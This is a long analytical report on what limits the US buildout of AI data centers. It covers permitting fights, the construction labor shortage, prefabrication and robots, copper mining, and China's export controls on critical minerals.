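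Fines alone probably wouldn't have changed xAI's decision, and an order to switch off the turbines would be a much greater threat. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 per day of violation (Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*, 2026). Leaving a one-gigawatt data center idle costs about $21 million a day, roughly 170 times as much. Even if a court counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation, the fine would be up to $8.6 million a day, less than half the cost of idling.

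xAI's neighbors have paid part of the price of its speed. Gaffney interviewed a family in Southaven whose children say that the noise keeps them awake, and who don't think they could afford to move.

### Ways around local approval

Developers can instead build on federal land, where a county has much less power to block a project. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers of more than 100 megawatts and to make federal land available. The Energy Department chose four of its sites to host them, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. But leasing federal land can trigger a NEPA review that a private site would avoid, and a project on federal land still needs an air permit and a source of power.

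Moving to another state works only while some states still welcome data centers. Patel said approvals should be easier to get in remote parts of Texas. But Gina Hinojosa, who won the governor's race in November, had called for a moratorium during her campaign, to last until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Texas may still remain welcoming, since the legislature would have to agree to any lasting limits.

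In the Persian Gulf, governments can provide land and power with little risk that local voters will object. But American companies need an export license to send the best chips there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. A rack of 72 chips uses a little over 100 kilowatts, so each allocation would use only about 50 megawatts. China can also approve and power sites quickly, but American export controls keep the most advanced chips out.

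Data centers in orbit would avoid zoning, grid queues and neighbors. In a suitable orbit, solar panels get almost constant sunlight. At 25% efficiency, a gigawatt would take about 3 square kilometers of panels, compared with almost 100 on the ground. Cooling is harder because a vacuum doesn't carry heat away. A flat radiator at 27°C sheds about 830 watts per square meter from its two sides combined, so radiating a gigawatt would take at least 1.2 square kilometers of radiators.

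Whether this makes sense depends on launch costs. If the chips, panels and radiators weighed 25 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt would weigh 25,000 tonnes. At $1,500 per kilogram, about the list price for a fully loaded Falcon Heavy rocket, launching it would cost $37.5 billion, as much as an entire data center on the ground. At $200 per kilogram, which Google researchers think possible by the mid-2030s, it would cost $5 billion. Repairs would also be very difficult. Orbit could become a real alternative in the 2030s, but it is unlikely to shorten this decade's queues.

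Data center satellites also need permission, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission to let it operate up to a million of them. But one federal agency may be easier to persuade than dozens of county boards.

### What AI can speed up

AI can already do much of the paperwork, including drafting applications, checking them for missing documents, modeling air pollution and sorting thousands of public comments. The American Public Power Association reports that many grid operators are adopting AI and other software for connection studies. In one test at MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, software from the company Pearl Street took 10 days to reproduce a study that had taken almost two years.

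AI could speed up the work of preparing and analyzing permit applications, but the legal steps would remain. Suppose an air permit takes 15 months: 5 to prepare the application, 7 for the agency's analysis, and 3 for public comments, a hearing and the decision. If AI made the preparation and analysis ten times as fast, the permit would take 4.2 months. With a five-month appeal like the one in Memphis, the whole process would fall from 20 months to 9.2, a little over twice as fast. Even if preparation and analysis took no time at all, that would save only another 1.2 months.

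Legislators could shorten comment periods, and courts could use AI to review documents faster. But people need some time to learn about a project and decide what they think of it. Opponents can also use AI to write objections and find errors in an application, so some projects might face more legal challenges.

### Who can waive the rules

People who want a faster buildout often describe approvals as a policy choice, and they are largely right. Congress exempted many fabs from NEPA, and Mississippi let xAI run turbines for a year without permits. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, California suspended its usual contracting rules, and builders replaced collapsed bridges on a Los Angeles freeway in 66 days. A government that considered AI equally urgent could remove much of the delay.

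But different parts of the government can disagree. The Justice Department wanted the Southaven suit dismissed, and a judge refused because the Clean Air Act gives citizens a right to sue. Congress could take that right away, but its members face the same voters who have been rejecting data centers. Waiving a permit also doesn't remove the pollution and noise it was meant to control, and opposition may grow with the buildout as more people live near turbines or pay for new power lines.

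Developers may do better by paying to make their projects less harmful than by trying to override opponents. One percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center is $380 million, or almost $7,000 for each of Southaven's roughly 55,000 residents. That money could buy cleaner turbines, better soundproofing or the homes closest to the site. Spending it wouldn't persuade everyone or replace a legally required permit, but leaving the finished site idle for six months would cost ten times as much.

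## Building trades, prefabrication and construction robots

Once a developer has its approvals, it needs thousands of workers to build the site. ThinkSet, a consulting firm's magazine, puts the peak workforce of a large American data center at 1,500 to 3,000, with up to 4,000 on bigger projects. The largest AI sites now exceed that. Meta's *One Year In* (2025) forecast a peak of 5,000 workers at its Louisiana campus by June 2026. In July 2026, Meta expanded the plan to 5 gigawatts and 7,500 construction jobs, according to Expansion Solutions (2026).

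Equipment operators generally level the ground first, then concrete and steel crews put up the building, and then pipefitters weld the cooling pipes while electricians run power from the substation to the racks. A shortage of electricians therefore mostly harms a project near its end, when the owner has already paid for nearly everything else.

### Hours per gigawatt

CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that each megawatt of data center takes about 5 person-years of on-site work, and each megawatt of power plant another 6. At 2,000 hours a year, a one-gigawatt data center would need 10 million hours, 1.8 million of them from electricians. That is several times as many electrician hours per megawatt as an office building needs, because AI racks draw more power and need backup circuits.

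The Stargate campus in Abilene suggests the real figure is higher. Oracle, which runs the site, says about 8,000 people have worked 20 million hours there (Chow 2026, *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*). The developer, Crusoe, designed the campus for 1.2 gigawatts, so it has taken around 17 million hours per gigawatt, 1.7 times CSIS's rate. The campus has its own gas plant, which may explain part of the gap. At $75 an hour, the labor would have cost $1.5 billion, within the 3% to 7% of total cost estimated earlier.

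At CSIS's rates, building ten gigawatts of data centers and ten gigawatts of power plants a year would take 110,000 workers, only a little over 1% of the roughly 8 million people in American construction. But if both kinds of construction grew 1.7-fold a year and each gigawatt still took as much labor, they would need almost 1.6 million workers five years later.

### Training an electrician

The main union for electricians, the IBEW, trains apprentices for five years, including 10,000 hours on the job. Non-union programs are only a year shorter, according to Quartz (2026). Apprentices work while they learn, so a new one adds some labor almost immediately. But licensed electricians have to supervise them and do the work on live circuits, and many states limit how many apprentices each electrician can supervise.

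Training programs are also short of teachers. CSIS reports that an electrician with data center experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year on a site, while instructors often earn $50,000 to $70,000. AI companies could easily close that gap, since paying 1,000 instructors an extra $50,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about 0.1% of the price of a one-gigawatt data center. Meta has announced that it will spend $115 million on trades training in 2026, according to the Chinese newspaper *Financial News*. Even so, most people who start training now won't qualify until 2030 or later.

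### Estimates of the shortage

Many of the most widely quoted figures on construction labor come from groups with a stake in the issue. Fortune (2026) reports that Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, estimates that construction needs 349,000 net new workers in 2026. That estimate covers the whole industry, and *Financial News* notes that most of those workers would replace retirees. According to ThinkSet, an average of 481,000 construction workers were unemployed in 2025, though many presumably lacked the skills employers needed or lived too far from the work.

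Another trade association, the Associated General Contractors, says that 92% of construction firms that were hiring had trouble finding qualified workers, according to a February article in Fortune. The same survey gave a similar figure in 2024, so it is weak evidence of how data centers have affected the labor shortage. While arguing for government support, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that its own plans would need about 20% of the country's existing workforce in trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics over five years.

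CSIS cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projection of about 81,000 job openings a year for electricians. Quartz describes the same number as a yearly "shortage" through 2034, but almost all the openings would come from people retiring or changing jobs. The BLS expects the number of electricians, now about 800,000, to grow 9% in a decade, or about 7,000 a year.

CSIS, which has less at stake, expects AI to require 63,000 to 140,000 more skilled workers by 2030 than the trades would add through normal growth. The high figure assumes 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity, half of the 100 gigawatts of AI data centers that Ostrovsky thinks possible by then. That difference and the hours at Abilene suggest that CSIS's high figure could be too low if the buildout continues at its recent pace.

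### Borrowing workers

Developers don't have to wait for apprentices to finish training, because they can hire workers from other kinds of construction. In the year through November 2026, contractors who work on houses lost 27,800 jobs, while those who work on data centers, factories and offices added 80,600, according to *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Even if everyone who left housing had switched, they would have filled only about a third of the new jobs. Ken Simonson, the Associated General Contractors' chief economist, attributes the slump in homebuilding mostly to high mortgage rates and house prices.

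Data centers can still draw on a large pool of workers from other construction. Oxford Economics expects data centers to make up only 4.5% of American construction activity in 2030. But the work is concentrated in a few places. One Abilene homebuilder told The Texas Tribune that houses have taken two months longer to build since the data centers came. In Louisiana, six large projects, including Meta's, would employ about 24% of the state's industrial construction workers at their peak in late 2026, according to 10/12 Industry Report.

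Workers who travel from elsewhere relieve these local shortages. Oracle (2026) says that fewer than 700 of the more than 2,700 workers at Project Jupiter, a data center campus in New Mexico, live in the state. Some of the others may commute from El Paso, just across the Texas border. Simonson says developers are willing to pay for travel, meals and housing. But moving an electrician from Ohio to NewMexico doesn't increase the national supply of workers. Immigration could, but the Trump administration's crackdown has reduced this traditional source of construction workers.

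An earlier crackdown suggests that such workers are hard to replace. Osmonbekov cites the consultancy KPMG's analysis of immigration enforcement between 2008 and 2013. Affected counties built fewer homes, and the price of a comparable new home rose 12% to 17% within three years, but construction wages didn't rise.

Overtime is the fastest way to add labor. An IBEW electrician told Chow that 60-hour weeks are now common on data center jobs. That is 50% more hours than a 40-hour week, but if tired workers get 15% less done per hour, each worker's weekly output rises only about 28%. With time-and-a-half pay after 40 hours, each unit of work would cost 37% more, which adds about 2% to the cost of a data center if labor was initially 5% of the total. Crews can make this change only once, and some of the burden falls on them. Three workers at Abilene broke their legs in separate accidents in 2025,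 and one subcontractor told investigators that its employees had been in a rush. Oracle says the site is much safer than the industry norm, but declined to give Chow the data.

Pay has risen less than talk of shortages might suggest. According to KPMG, pay at nonresidential electrical contractors was 6.7% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 2.6% at residential ones. That was the widest gap since at least 2000. If it lasted five years, nonresidential pay would rise about 22% relative to residential pay. Weekly pay also rises when people work longer hours, so the hourly premium may be growing more slowly. Individual sites can pay far more than average. An Abilene electrician quoted by *Financial News* guessed that data centers there paid at least three times as much as local subcontractors, and said one company had lost 42 electricians in a day.

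### Fifty years without productivity growth

Builders could also get more done with the same workers, but the American record is discouraging. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) found that real value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Manufacturing output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

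They tested the obvious explanations and ruled out most of them. Construction didn't run short of equipment, since its capital per worker grew slightly faster than in the rest of the economy. Three counts of its workforce moved together, so miscounting workers is unlikely to be the cause.

The price index matters much more. To measure real output, statisticians divide what builders earn by an index of construction prices. After 1970 that index rose 5.5% a year, compared with 3.4% for prices in the whole economy. If the index misses improvements in quality, measured output is too low. Goolsbee and Syverson showed that with the economy-wide index instead, construction productivity would have grown almost as fast as productivity overall. The construction index could still be right, because inefficient building would also push prices up. The prices of materials and labor rose at nearly the same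 pace as elsewhere, and builders' margins barely changed.

Counting homes built per worker measures productivity without a price index. Builders completed 2.6 single-family homes per worker per year in the early 1990s and about 2.4 in the late 2010s. New homes got larger, so floor area per worker rose about 0.5% a year, compared with 2% a year for output per worker in the whole economy over the same period.

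Other economists have tried to measure quality better. *Measuring productivity growth in construction* (Sveikauskas, Rowe and colleagues, 2018) used more reliable price indexes for a few types of building. Goolsbee and Syverson describe this line of work as finding smaller declines in productivity, and modest growth for some types. *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* (Garcia and Molloy, 2023) estimated the effect of unmeasured quality and found that, even with generous assumptions, it was too small to change the view that productivity growth has been weak. So the size of the decline is uncertain, but productivity does appear to have stagnated for a long time.

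A leading explanation for construction's stagnant productivity is that local land-use rules keep projects small, which keeps builders small too. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* that homes built per worker stagnated from 1900 to 1940, rose rapidly after the Second World War and fell sharply after 1970, about when such rules multiplied. Small firms have less reason to invest in new methods. Manufacturers spend at least ten times as large a share of revenue on research as construction companies do, according to a Cato Institute brief on the paper.

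Land-use rules can't be the whole explanation. Construction productivity also fell in 16 of the 29 countries for which Goolsbee and Syverson had comparable data from 1996 to 2019, and those countries have different rules. The postwar boom still shows that construction can improve quickly under the right conditions.

Data centers meet some of those conditions, since a few companies order very large buildings and can repeat the same design. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that American homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if they were as large as manufacturing firms, assuming that half of the link between size and productivity is causal. A gain that big would be excellent for housing, but it would offset less than one year's growth in an industry growing 1.7-fold a year.

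### Moving the work into a factory

Car makers produced 4.8 cars per employee in 1939 and about 25 in 2020, according to NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity*. Prefabrication is meant to bring some of that progress to construction. Workers make parts of a building or electrical system indoors, using the same tools and design each time, and crews then assemble them on site.

To build a power room, factory workers start with a steel frame about the size of a shipping container. They bolt in the switchgear, the backup batteries and the electronics that keep power steady, join them with copper bars, and run the control wiring. Engineers then test the unit with an artificial load before it leaves the factory. At the site, a crane lowers it onto a concrete pad. Electricians connect the incoming and outgoing cables, and the testing team checks that the unit works with the equipment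 around it.

Cooling units are also prefabricated. Factory workers mount pumps, filters and heat exchangers on a frame, weld the pipes between them, clean out the debris and test for leaks. Pipefitters on the site then bolt together a few large joints instead of welding hundreds of small ones. They still have to flush the complete system, because a bit of metal from any pipe could block the narrow channels that cool the chips.

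A factory can even build a whole data hall in slices that each fit on a truck and come with a floor, lights, pipes and overhead power bars. Crews line the slices up, remove the temporary walls and connect the pipes and power. The racks usually travel separately, since each weighs well over a ton and holds chips that the owner doesn't want sitting in a half-finished building. Meta simplified the building itself in 2025, when it began putting some data centers in large weatherproof tents with prefabricated power and cooling equipment.

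Prefabrication saves time largely because a factory can build components while crews prepare the site. Suppose preparing the site takes six months and building the electrical rooms there takes another eight, for a total of 14. If a factory starts on the rooms when the site work begins, they arrive after eight months and take two more to install, so the whole job takes ten. Even if installation were instant, the job would still take eight months, because the factory work is now the slowest step.

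### How much prefabrication saves

Vendors advertise large time savings from prefabrication. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, says that its prefabricated data centers take up to 50% less time to deploy than those built on site, and that its ready-made overhead systems cut the time to fit out a data hall by up to 85%. Both figures are best cases against a baseline that Vertiv chose, and a faster fit-out shortens only one stage of the project.

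McKinsey estimated in 2019 that modular construction could shorten projects by 20% to 50%. The estimate was for buildings in general, especially homes and hotels, which have far less wiring and piping than a data center.

Better evidence comes from Saint Joseph Hospital in Denver, where the contractor Mortenson prefabricated bathrooms, wall panels and overhead racks of pipes and cables. A University of Colorado study found that this moved about 150,000 hours of work off the site and saved 72 working days, roughly a tenth of the schedule. The measured benefits were worth $1.13 for each dollar spent on prefabrication. Mortenson took part in the study, so it isn't fully independent either, but it compared costs and hours on a real building.

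Data centers could save more than that, because they repeat the same rooms many more times than a hospital does. Compass, a data center developer, has agreed to buy up to 1,500 modular power units from Siemens, an order large enough to let a factory specialize. Without steady orders, a factory can be a liability. Katerra, an American start-up, raised about $2 billion to prefabricate apartment buildings and collapsed in 2021, partly because it expanded before its methods worked reliably.

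### What still has to happen on site

Roads limit the size of a module. In most American states, a truck needs a special permit if its load is wider than 8.5 feet or if the truck and load together weigh more than 80,000 pounds. Each state on the route also has its own rules about escorts and travel times for wider loads. So manufacturers often split a room into pieces, and each split adds connections that workers have to make on site.

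Building codes vary too. The National Electrical Code is revised every three years, and states adopt different editions and add their own changes, so a unit that passes inspection in Texas may need changes in Ohio. Inspectors also can't see wiring behind a closed panel. Many states let an approved agency inspect and label modules in the factory, which solves much of this problem, but the local inspector still has to approve the foundations and connections.

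Changes in chips also make prefabrication harder. A factory works best when it builds the same design for years, but Nvidia plans to go from racks that draw a little over 100 kilowatts to racks that draw about 600. A power room designed for today's racks might not suit the next ones. Developers can leave spare space or keep the power equipment separate from the data hall, but both reduce the savings from prefabrication.

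The final connections are the hardest work to move into a factory. Electricians have to join cables from different factories, tighten each joint to the right force and check that every wire goes where the drawing says. A loose joint carrying thousands of amps can overheat and start a fire. Engineers then test the whole site by running heaters in place of the servers, cutting the grid power and checking whether the batteries and generators take over. Factory tests make failures less likely, but they can't show how equipment from a dozen suppliers will work together.

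### Construction robots, job by job

Robots could take over some of the work that remains. They do best at jobs that repeat thousands of times in an open space. The table gives a strong recent result for each task that has one. Most of the figures come from the companies that make or use the robots.

| Task | Result | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying | Civ Robotics' rover marks up to 3,000 points a day on solar farms | Set reference points, check the marks |
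| Earthmoving | Bedrock Robotics' excavators loaded over 65,000 cubic yards of earth at a factory site in 2025 | Supervise, drive the trucks, dig near buried pipes |
| Placing solar panels | AES's Maximo robots had placed 100 megawatts of panels in California by early 2026 | Supply the panels, finish the fastening, connect the wires |
| Drilling | A robot from DeWalt and August Robotics drilled over 90,000 floor holes in data centers | Set up the robot, install the anchors |
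| Pulling cable | Motorized winches supply the force | Plan the route, guide the cable, fix it in place |
| Terminating wires | Machines cut, strip and crimp wires in factories | Nearly all of the work on site |

DeWalt, a toolmaker, says its robot drills up to ten times as fast as people do and saved a total of 80 weeks over ten phases of data center construction. That averages eight weeks per phase, which is plausible only if other crews were waiting for the holes. The robot saves little labor. If drilling takes 2% of a site's hours, doing it ten times as fast saves 1.8% of them.

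Earthmoving and solar robots could matter more for power supply than for the data center itself. A steady gigawatt of solar power would need 4 gigawatts of panels, 40 times what the Maximo robots had placed at the California site. The ground there is flat and every row is the same, so a robot can repeat nearly identical movements all day.

Pulling and terminating cable are much harder to automate. Cable bends, twists and catches on things, and it may have to pass through a tray already full of other cables. To terminate it, an electrician has to find the right wire, cut it to length, strip the insulation without damaging the metal, press on a connector and bolt it down in a cramped cabinet. A factory robot can do parts of this when a fixture holds each wire in exactly the right place, but wires on a building site are rarely positioned that precisely. Robots have therefore made the least progress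 on these two jobs, which are the ones electricians most need help with.

AI could also help by directing human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to happen before capable robots arrive. If this let each licensed electrician safely supervise more apprentices, it would avoid part of the training delay, but states would have to change their rules.

### Humanoid robots

A general-purpose humanoid robot would replace the separate machines otherwise needed for each task. Market researchers estimate that companies shipped about 13,000 to 18,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly from China. Production is rising quickly. AgiBot, a Chinese maker, announced its 5,000th robot in December 2025 and its 10,000th about three months later, though its totals include some non-humanoid robots.

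Humanoids can't yet do the work of a full-time builder. If each one could, 15,000 of them would supply 30 million hours a year, enough for one and a half Abilene campuses. Many go to laboratories, exhibitions and places that collect training data, and the best factory results involve simple, repetitive jobs. Figure, an American company, says its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over 11 months. They ran for about 1,250 hours, less than a full-time employee would work in that time.

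Loading parts is far easier for a robot than wiring a switchboard. The parts arrive in the same place each time, and a mistake wastes a few seconds. On a construction site, the floor may be wet or unfinished, the task changes from day to day, and a mistake with a high-voltage cable can kill someone. A robot also has to be reliable enough that checking its work takes less time than doing it by hand.

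The number of robots may not be the main constraint for long. If annual output doubled each year from 15,000 robots in 2025, it would reach 480,000 in 2030, even if robots did little to build one another. Their skill is harder to forecast. AI's rapid progress in software gives some reason to expect improvement, but a robot also needs good hands and data about touch to feel whether a connector is seated properly.

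### A fivefold gain, and the next one

Take a site that needs 20 million hours of labor, as Abilene has. Suppose prefabrication moves 60% of them to factories and robots halve the rest. The hours left on the site are

20 million × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 4 million,

or 20% of the original. The same crews could then build five such sites in the time that one used to take.

| Hours moved to factories | Robots' cut in the remaining hours | Site hours left | Sites the same crews can build |
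|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 60% | 10% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 60% | 50% | 20% | 5 |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 10 |

Today's robots probably cut labor hours by closer to 10% than 50%, since they do little of the wiring and piping. Moving 60% of the hours off site is also ambitious. The Denver hospital shows that prefabrication can move a lot of work, but not that a data center can reach that share.

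Work moved from the site to a factory still takes labor. If factory workers do 12 million hours of site work in half the time, each data center still takes 6 million factory hours. Five data centers take 30 million factory hours, plus 20 million hours on the sites. Total employment would have to rise 2.5-fold to build five times as much. Factory work is easier to expand, because employers can train people for a single task and put the factory where workers already live. It is also easier to automate, so over time robots may save more labor in the factory than on the site.

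Average labor savings can hide a shortage in one trade. Suppose electricians work 6 million of the original hours, prefabrication moves half of those off-site, and robots save only 10% of what remains. Each site then needs 2.7 million electrician hours, so the same electricians can build about 2.2 sites instead of five. Other workers would have time to spare, but most couldn't legally do the electricians' jobs without years of training.

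The next fivefold gain would require cutting site hours from 4 million to 800,000. Suppose that 1 million of those hours, or 5% of the original job, go to final connections, whole-site tests, inspections and unexpected repairs that neither factories nor robots can reduce. Even if the other 3 million hours were eliminated, crews could build only four times as much as after the first gain, or 20 times as much as at the start.

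Builders would have to redesign that work as well. If plug-in connectors, standard modules and factory inspections halved the 1 million hours, and robots did 90% of everything else, the total would be

500,000 + 0.1 × 3 million = 800,000 hours.

That is exactly the second fivefold gain, but it requires robots to do nearly all the remaining installation work and inspectors to accept a new way of checking it.

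The first gain would also take time to spread. If the buildout grew 70% a year, it would use up a fivefold gain in about three years. If builders took five years to achieve that gain, the number of sites the same crews could complete would grow 38% a year. Adding 5% more workers each year would raise that to 45%, still well below 70%.

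## Minerals and refined materials

Most of the electrical cable in a data center is copper, and some of the equipment it connects depends on small amounts of rarer materials. The world could run short of these minerals because there is too little ore in the ground, companies open mines too slowly, or one country controls the refineries that turn ore into usable metal. Slow mine openings are the main problem for copper, while control of refining is the main problem for gallium, germanium and rare earths.

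Copper ore is plentiful. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, puts world reserves at 980 million tonnes, or 43 years of mining at the 2025 rate of 23 million tonnes a year. Reserves include only the known ore that companies can profitably mine today. Geologists estimate that another 3.5 billion tonnes remain undiscovered.

Ore quality is falling, however. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that South American mines got 1.3 tonnes of copper from every 100 tonnes of ore in 2000 and now get 0.7. They have to dig up and crush almost twice as much ore for the same amount of metal.

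### Copper per gigawatt

S&P Global estimates that an AI training data center contains about 39,000 tonnes of copper per gigawatt. In China the figure is 47,000, because operators there install more backup equipment.

The power supply needs copper too. S&P Global expects new generators and power lines for data centers to take 1.0 million tonnes a year by 2040, when companies would be adding 36 gigawatts of data centers a year. That is about 28,000 tonnes per gigawatt, which brings the total to 67,000 tonnes per gigawatt.

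The amount of copper needed for power supply varies a lot from site to site. Solar power takes about 2,200 tonnes per gigawatt of panels, so the 4 gigawatts of panels needed to supply a steady gigawatt would contain 8,800 tonnes, not counting batteries. A site with its own gas turbines needs few new power lines. *Grid infrastructure requirements reshape base metals demand outlook to 2040* (Jardim, 2026) gives an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that the whole system uses three to four times as much base metal as the data center itself. That ratio can't be applied directly to S&P Global's figure of 39,000 tonnes of copper, because base metals include aluminum and Wood Mackenzie seems to count a site's power equipment as part of the wider system, while S&P Global includes it in the 39,000 tonnes.

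The table compares the copper needed for new AI data centers with the 29 million tonnes the world refined in 2025, including recycled metal. It starts from the middle of Patel's range for AI chip output in 2026.

| New AI capacity per year | Copper in the data centers | Including power supply | Share of 2025 refined output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 gigawatts | 1.0 million tonnes | 1.7 million tonnes | 6% |
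| 50 gigawatts | 2.0 million tonnes | 3.4 million tonnes | 12% |
| 100 gigawatts | 3.9 million tonnes | 6.7 million tonnes | 23% |
| 200 gigawatts (Patel's ceiling) | 7.8 million tonnes | 13.4 million tonnes | 46% |

AI still uses fairly little copper. S&P Global estimates that data centers of all kinds, including their power supply, used 1.1 million tonnes in 2025. The world's mines lost more than that, 1.5 million tonnes of output, to floods, a deadly mudflow and other disruptions that year, according to *Acid test* (2026).

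In most forecasts, AI remains a small user of copper. UBS predicts that data centers will use 1.55 million tonnes in 2030, according to *GCC Copper Demand Set to Surge on AI and Power Infrastructure Boom* (2026), and S&P Global predicts 2.5 million in 2040. These forecasts assume a slow buildout. S&P Global expects companies to add 28 gigawatts of data centers in 2030, which is within Patel's range for AI chips in 2026. S&P Global's forecast for AI looks too low, even though mining companies, which would benefit from fears of a shortage, helped fund the study.

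Cost won't stop AI companies from buying copper. Copper passed $14,000 a tonne in May 2026. At that price, the copper in a one-gigawatt data center costs about $550 million, or 1.4% of the total cost. If the price tripled, the data center would cost about 3% more.

Finding enough copper would be harder. Copper mine output has grown about 2.4% a year since 2010. Four more years at that rate would add 2.3 million tonnes, a fifth of the extra copper AI would need to go from 25 to 200 gigawatts a year. Much of the rest would have to come from other users or from designs that need less copper.

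Designs that use less copper are on the way. Optical fiber between racks could save 4,000 to 5,000 tonnes of copper per gigawatt. Home's *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect* describes Nvidia's plan to distribute power at 800 volts, which lets a wire of the same thickness carry 157% more power, so the wiring would need about 60% less copper. Aluminum already replaces copper in most overhead power lines, but builders prefer copper inside data centers because it takes up less space and is safer in a fire. If all these changes halved the copper needed per gigawatt, AI would still use 23% of today's refined copper output at Patel's ceiling.

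### Seventeen years to open a mine

A new copper mine takes 17 years on average to go from discovery to production, according to S&P Global's data on 214 mines. The first 12 years go to exploration, studies, permits and lawsuits. The owner then takes 2.6 years to commit to construction. Building the mine takes 2.3 years, only slightly longer than building a gigawatt-scale data center.

Copper is usually spread thinly through a huge volume of rock, so geologists have to drill many holes to find out how much is there. A large mine may also need its own road, power line and water supply, each with its own reviews, and people nearby often worry about their water. In Peru, a consultation with Indigenous communities can halt a project. Lawsuits are still holding up development of the Resolution deposit in Arizona, and the IEA leaves it out of even its optimistic supply forecast.

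Mines that opened in the late 2000s took an average of 13 years from discovery to opening, while those that opened in the early 2020s took 18. Part of this increase may be an artifact of which mines were counted. S&P Global's 17-year average covers only deposits discovered since 1983. If the comparison uses the same cutoff, a mine that opened in 2008 could have taken at most 25 years, while one that opened in 2022 could have taken up to 39.

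Some of the delay is also by choice, because an owner may leave a deposit undeveloped for years when the copper price is too low. S&P Global calculates that at the average 2025 price of $9,500 a tonne, only about 60% of planned new capacity would earn a 15% return. Prices have since risen by over 40%, which should make more projects worth building. Expansions of existing mines are often the quickest projects to build, and they make up almost half of the new supply on S&P Global's list.

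Rich ore helps as well. The unusually rich Kakula deposit in the Democratic Republic of the Congo began producing in 2021, about five years after its discovery. It also lies next to a deposit that the same company had already explored. But flooding in 2025 cut the mine's output to almost a third below its target.

The IEA expects mines to supply 25% less copper than the world will need in 2035, even with the projects now planned. In its forecast the year before, the gap was 30%. Higher prices would close the gap, partly by pushing some buyers out of the market.

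### Who refines it

China mines 8% of the world's copper but refines almost half of it. This gives China some power over the market, but refining capacity isn't what limits the copper supply. Chinese companies have built so many smelters that mines can now have their ore processed almost for free, and smelters outside China run at less than 70% of capacity.

A refining process can still run short of other inputs. More than 15% of newly mined copper comes from plants that use sulfuric acid to dissolve the metal out of the ore. The Middle East conflict cut off much of the sulfur used to make the acid, and China banned exports of the acid from May 2026 until the end of the year. *Acid test* reports that some producers had only 30 to 60 days of stocks left.

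Refining is even more concentrated for many other minerals. The IEA reports that the top refining country's average share, excluding rare earths, rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The table describes five materials that the loop needs in small amounts.

| Material | Use in the loop | Main suppliers | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Efficient power electronics, lasers for optical links | China | Silicon or silicon carbide in power electronics, scrap from wafer making |
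| Germanium | Cores of optical fibers, some fast chips | China, with some refining in Belgium, Canada and Germany | Few for the best fibers, but recycling is well established |
| Rare earths | Magnets in robots, fans, hard drives and wind turbines | China | Weaker magnets, motors without magnets, very little recycling so far |
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles that hold molten silicon | Spruce Pine, North Carolina | Synthetic quartz at a higher cost, wafer makers' stocks |
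| Helium | Cooling wafers and finding leaks in chip factories | United States, Qatar | Other gases for some jobs, recycling systems, but it is hard to store for long |

Gallium is common in the ground but scarce on the market. China produces 99% of the world's newly extracted gallium, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2026). Bauxite, the ore of aluminum, contains about 50 parts per million of gallium. The world mines more than 400 million tonnes of bauxite a year, which would contain about 20,000 tonnes of gallium, roughly 20 times the amount extracted. Most aluminum producers don't recover it. Companies have announced new gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

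Because gallium and germanium are by-products, their supply responds weakly to price. A zinc producer won't mine much more zinc just because the traces of germanium in it have become valuable. It can install equipment to recover more of the germanium, but after that its germanium output depends on the market for zinc. Replacing copper cables with optical links saves copper but can worsen this supply problem, because the fibers need more germanium and some of the lasers need more gallium.

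Supplies of quartz and helium depend less on China but are vulnerable in other ways. Spruce Pine supplies most of the world's purest natural quartz. Hurricane Helene shut its mines in September 2024, but they restarted within a few weeks, and wafer makers had stocks to draw on. The disruption to helium was more serious. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the Middle East conflict disrupted production in Qatar, the largest exporter, and that this affected chip manufacturing.

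### China's export controls

China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 it added license requirements for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. That October it announced controls on five more, along with rules for foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths.

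Because of the export controls, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China by the spring of 2026, and germanium almost three times as much. The April 2025 controls also disrupted deliveries, forcing some carmakers to cut production or stop it temporarily, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

China has since paused some of the controls, but only for short periods:

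- It has suspended the October 2025 rules until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).
- It has suspended the ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that sales to American military users are still banned.
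- The April 2025 licenses remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

Data centers need so little of these materials that paying five times the price would hardly matter. Being refused a license is a much bigger problem because, as with a council's approval, buyers can't get one by paying more.

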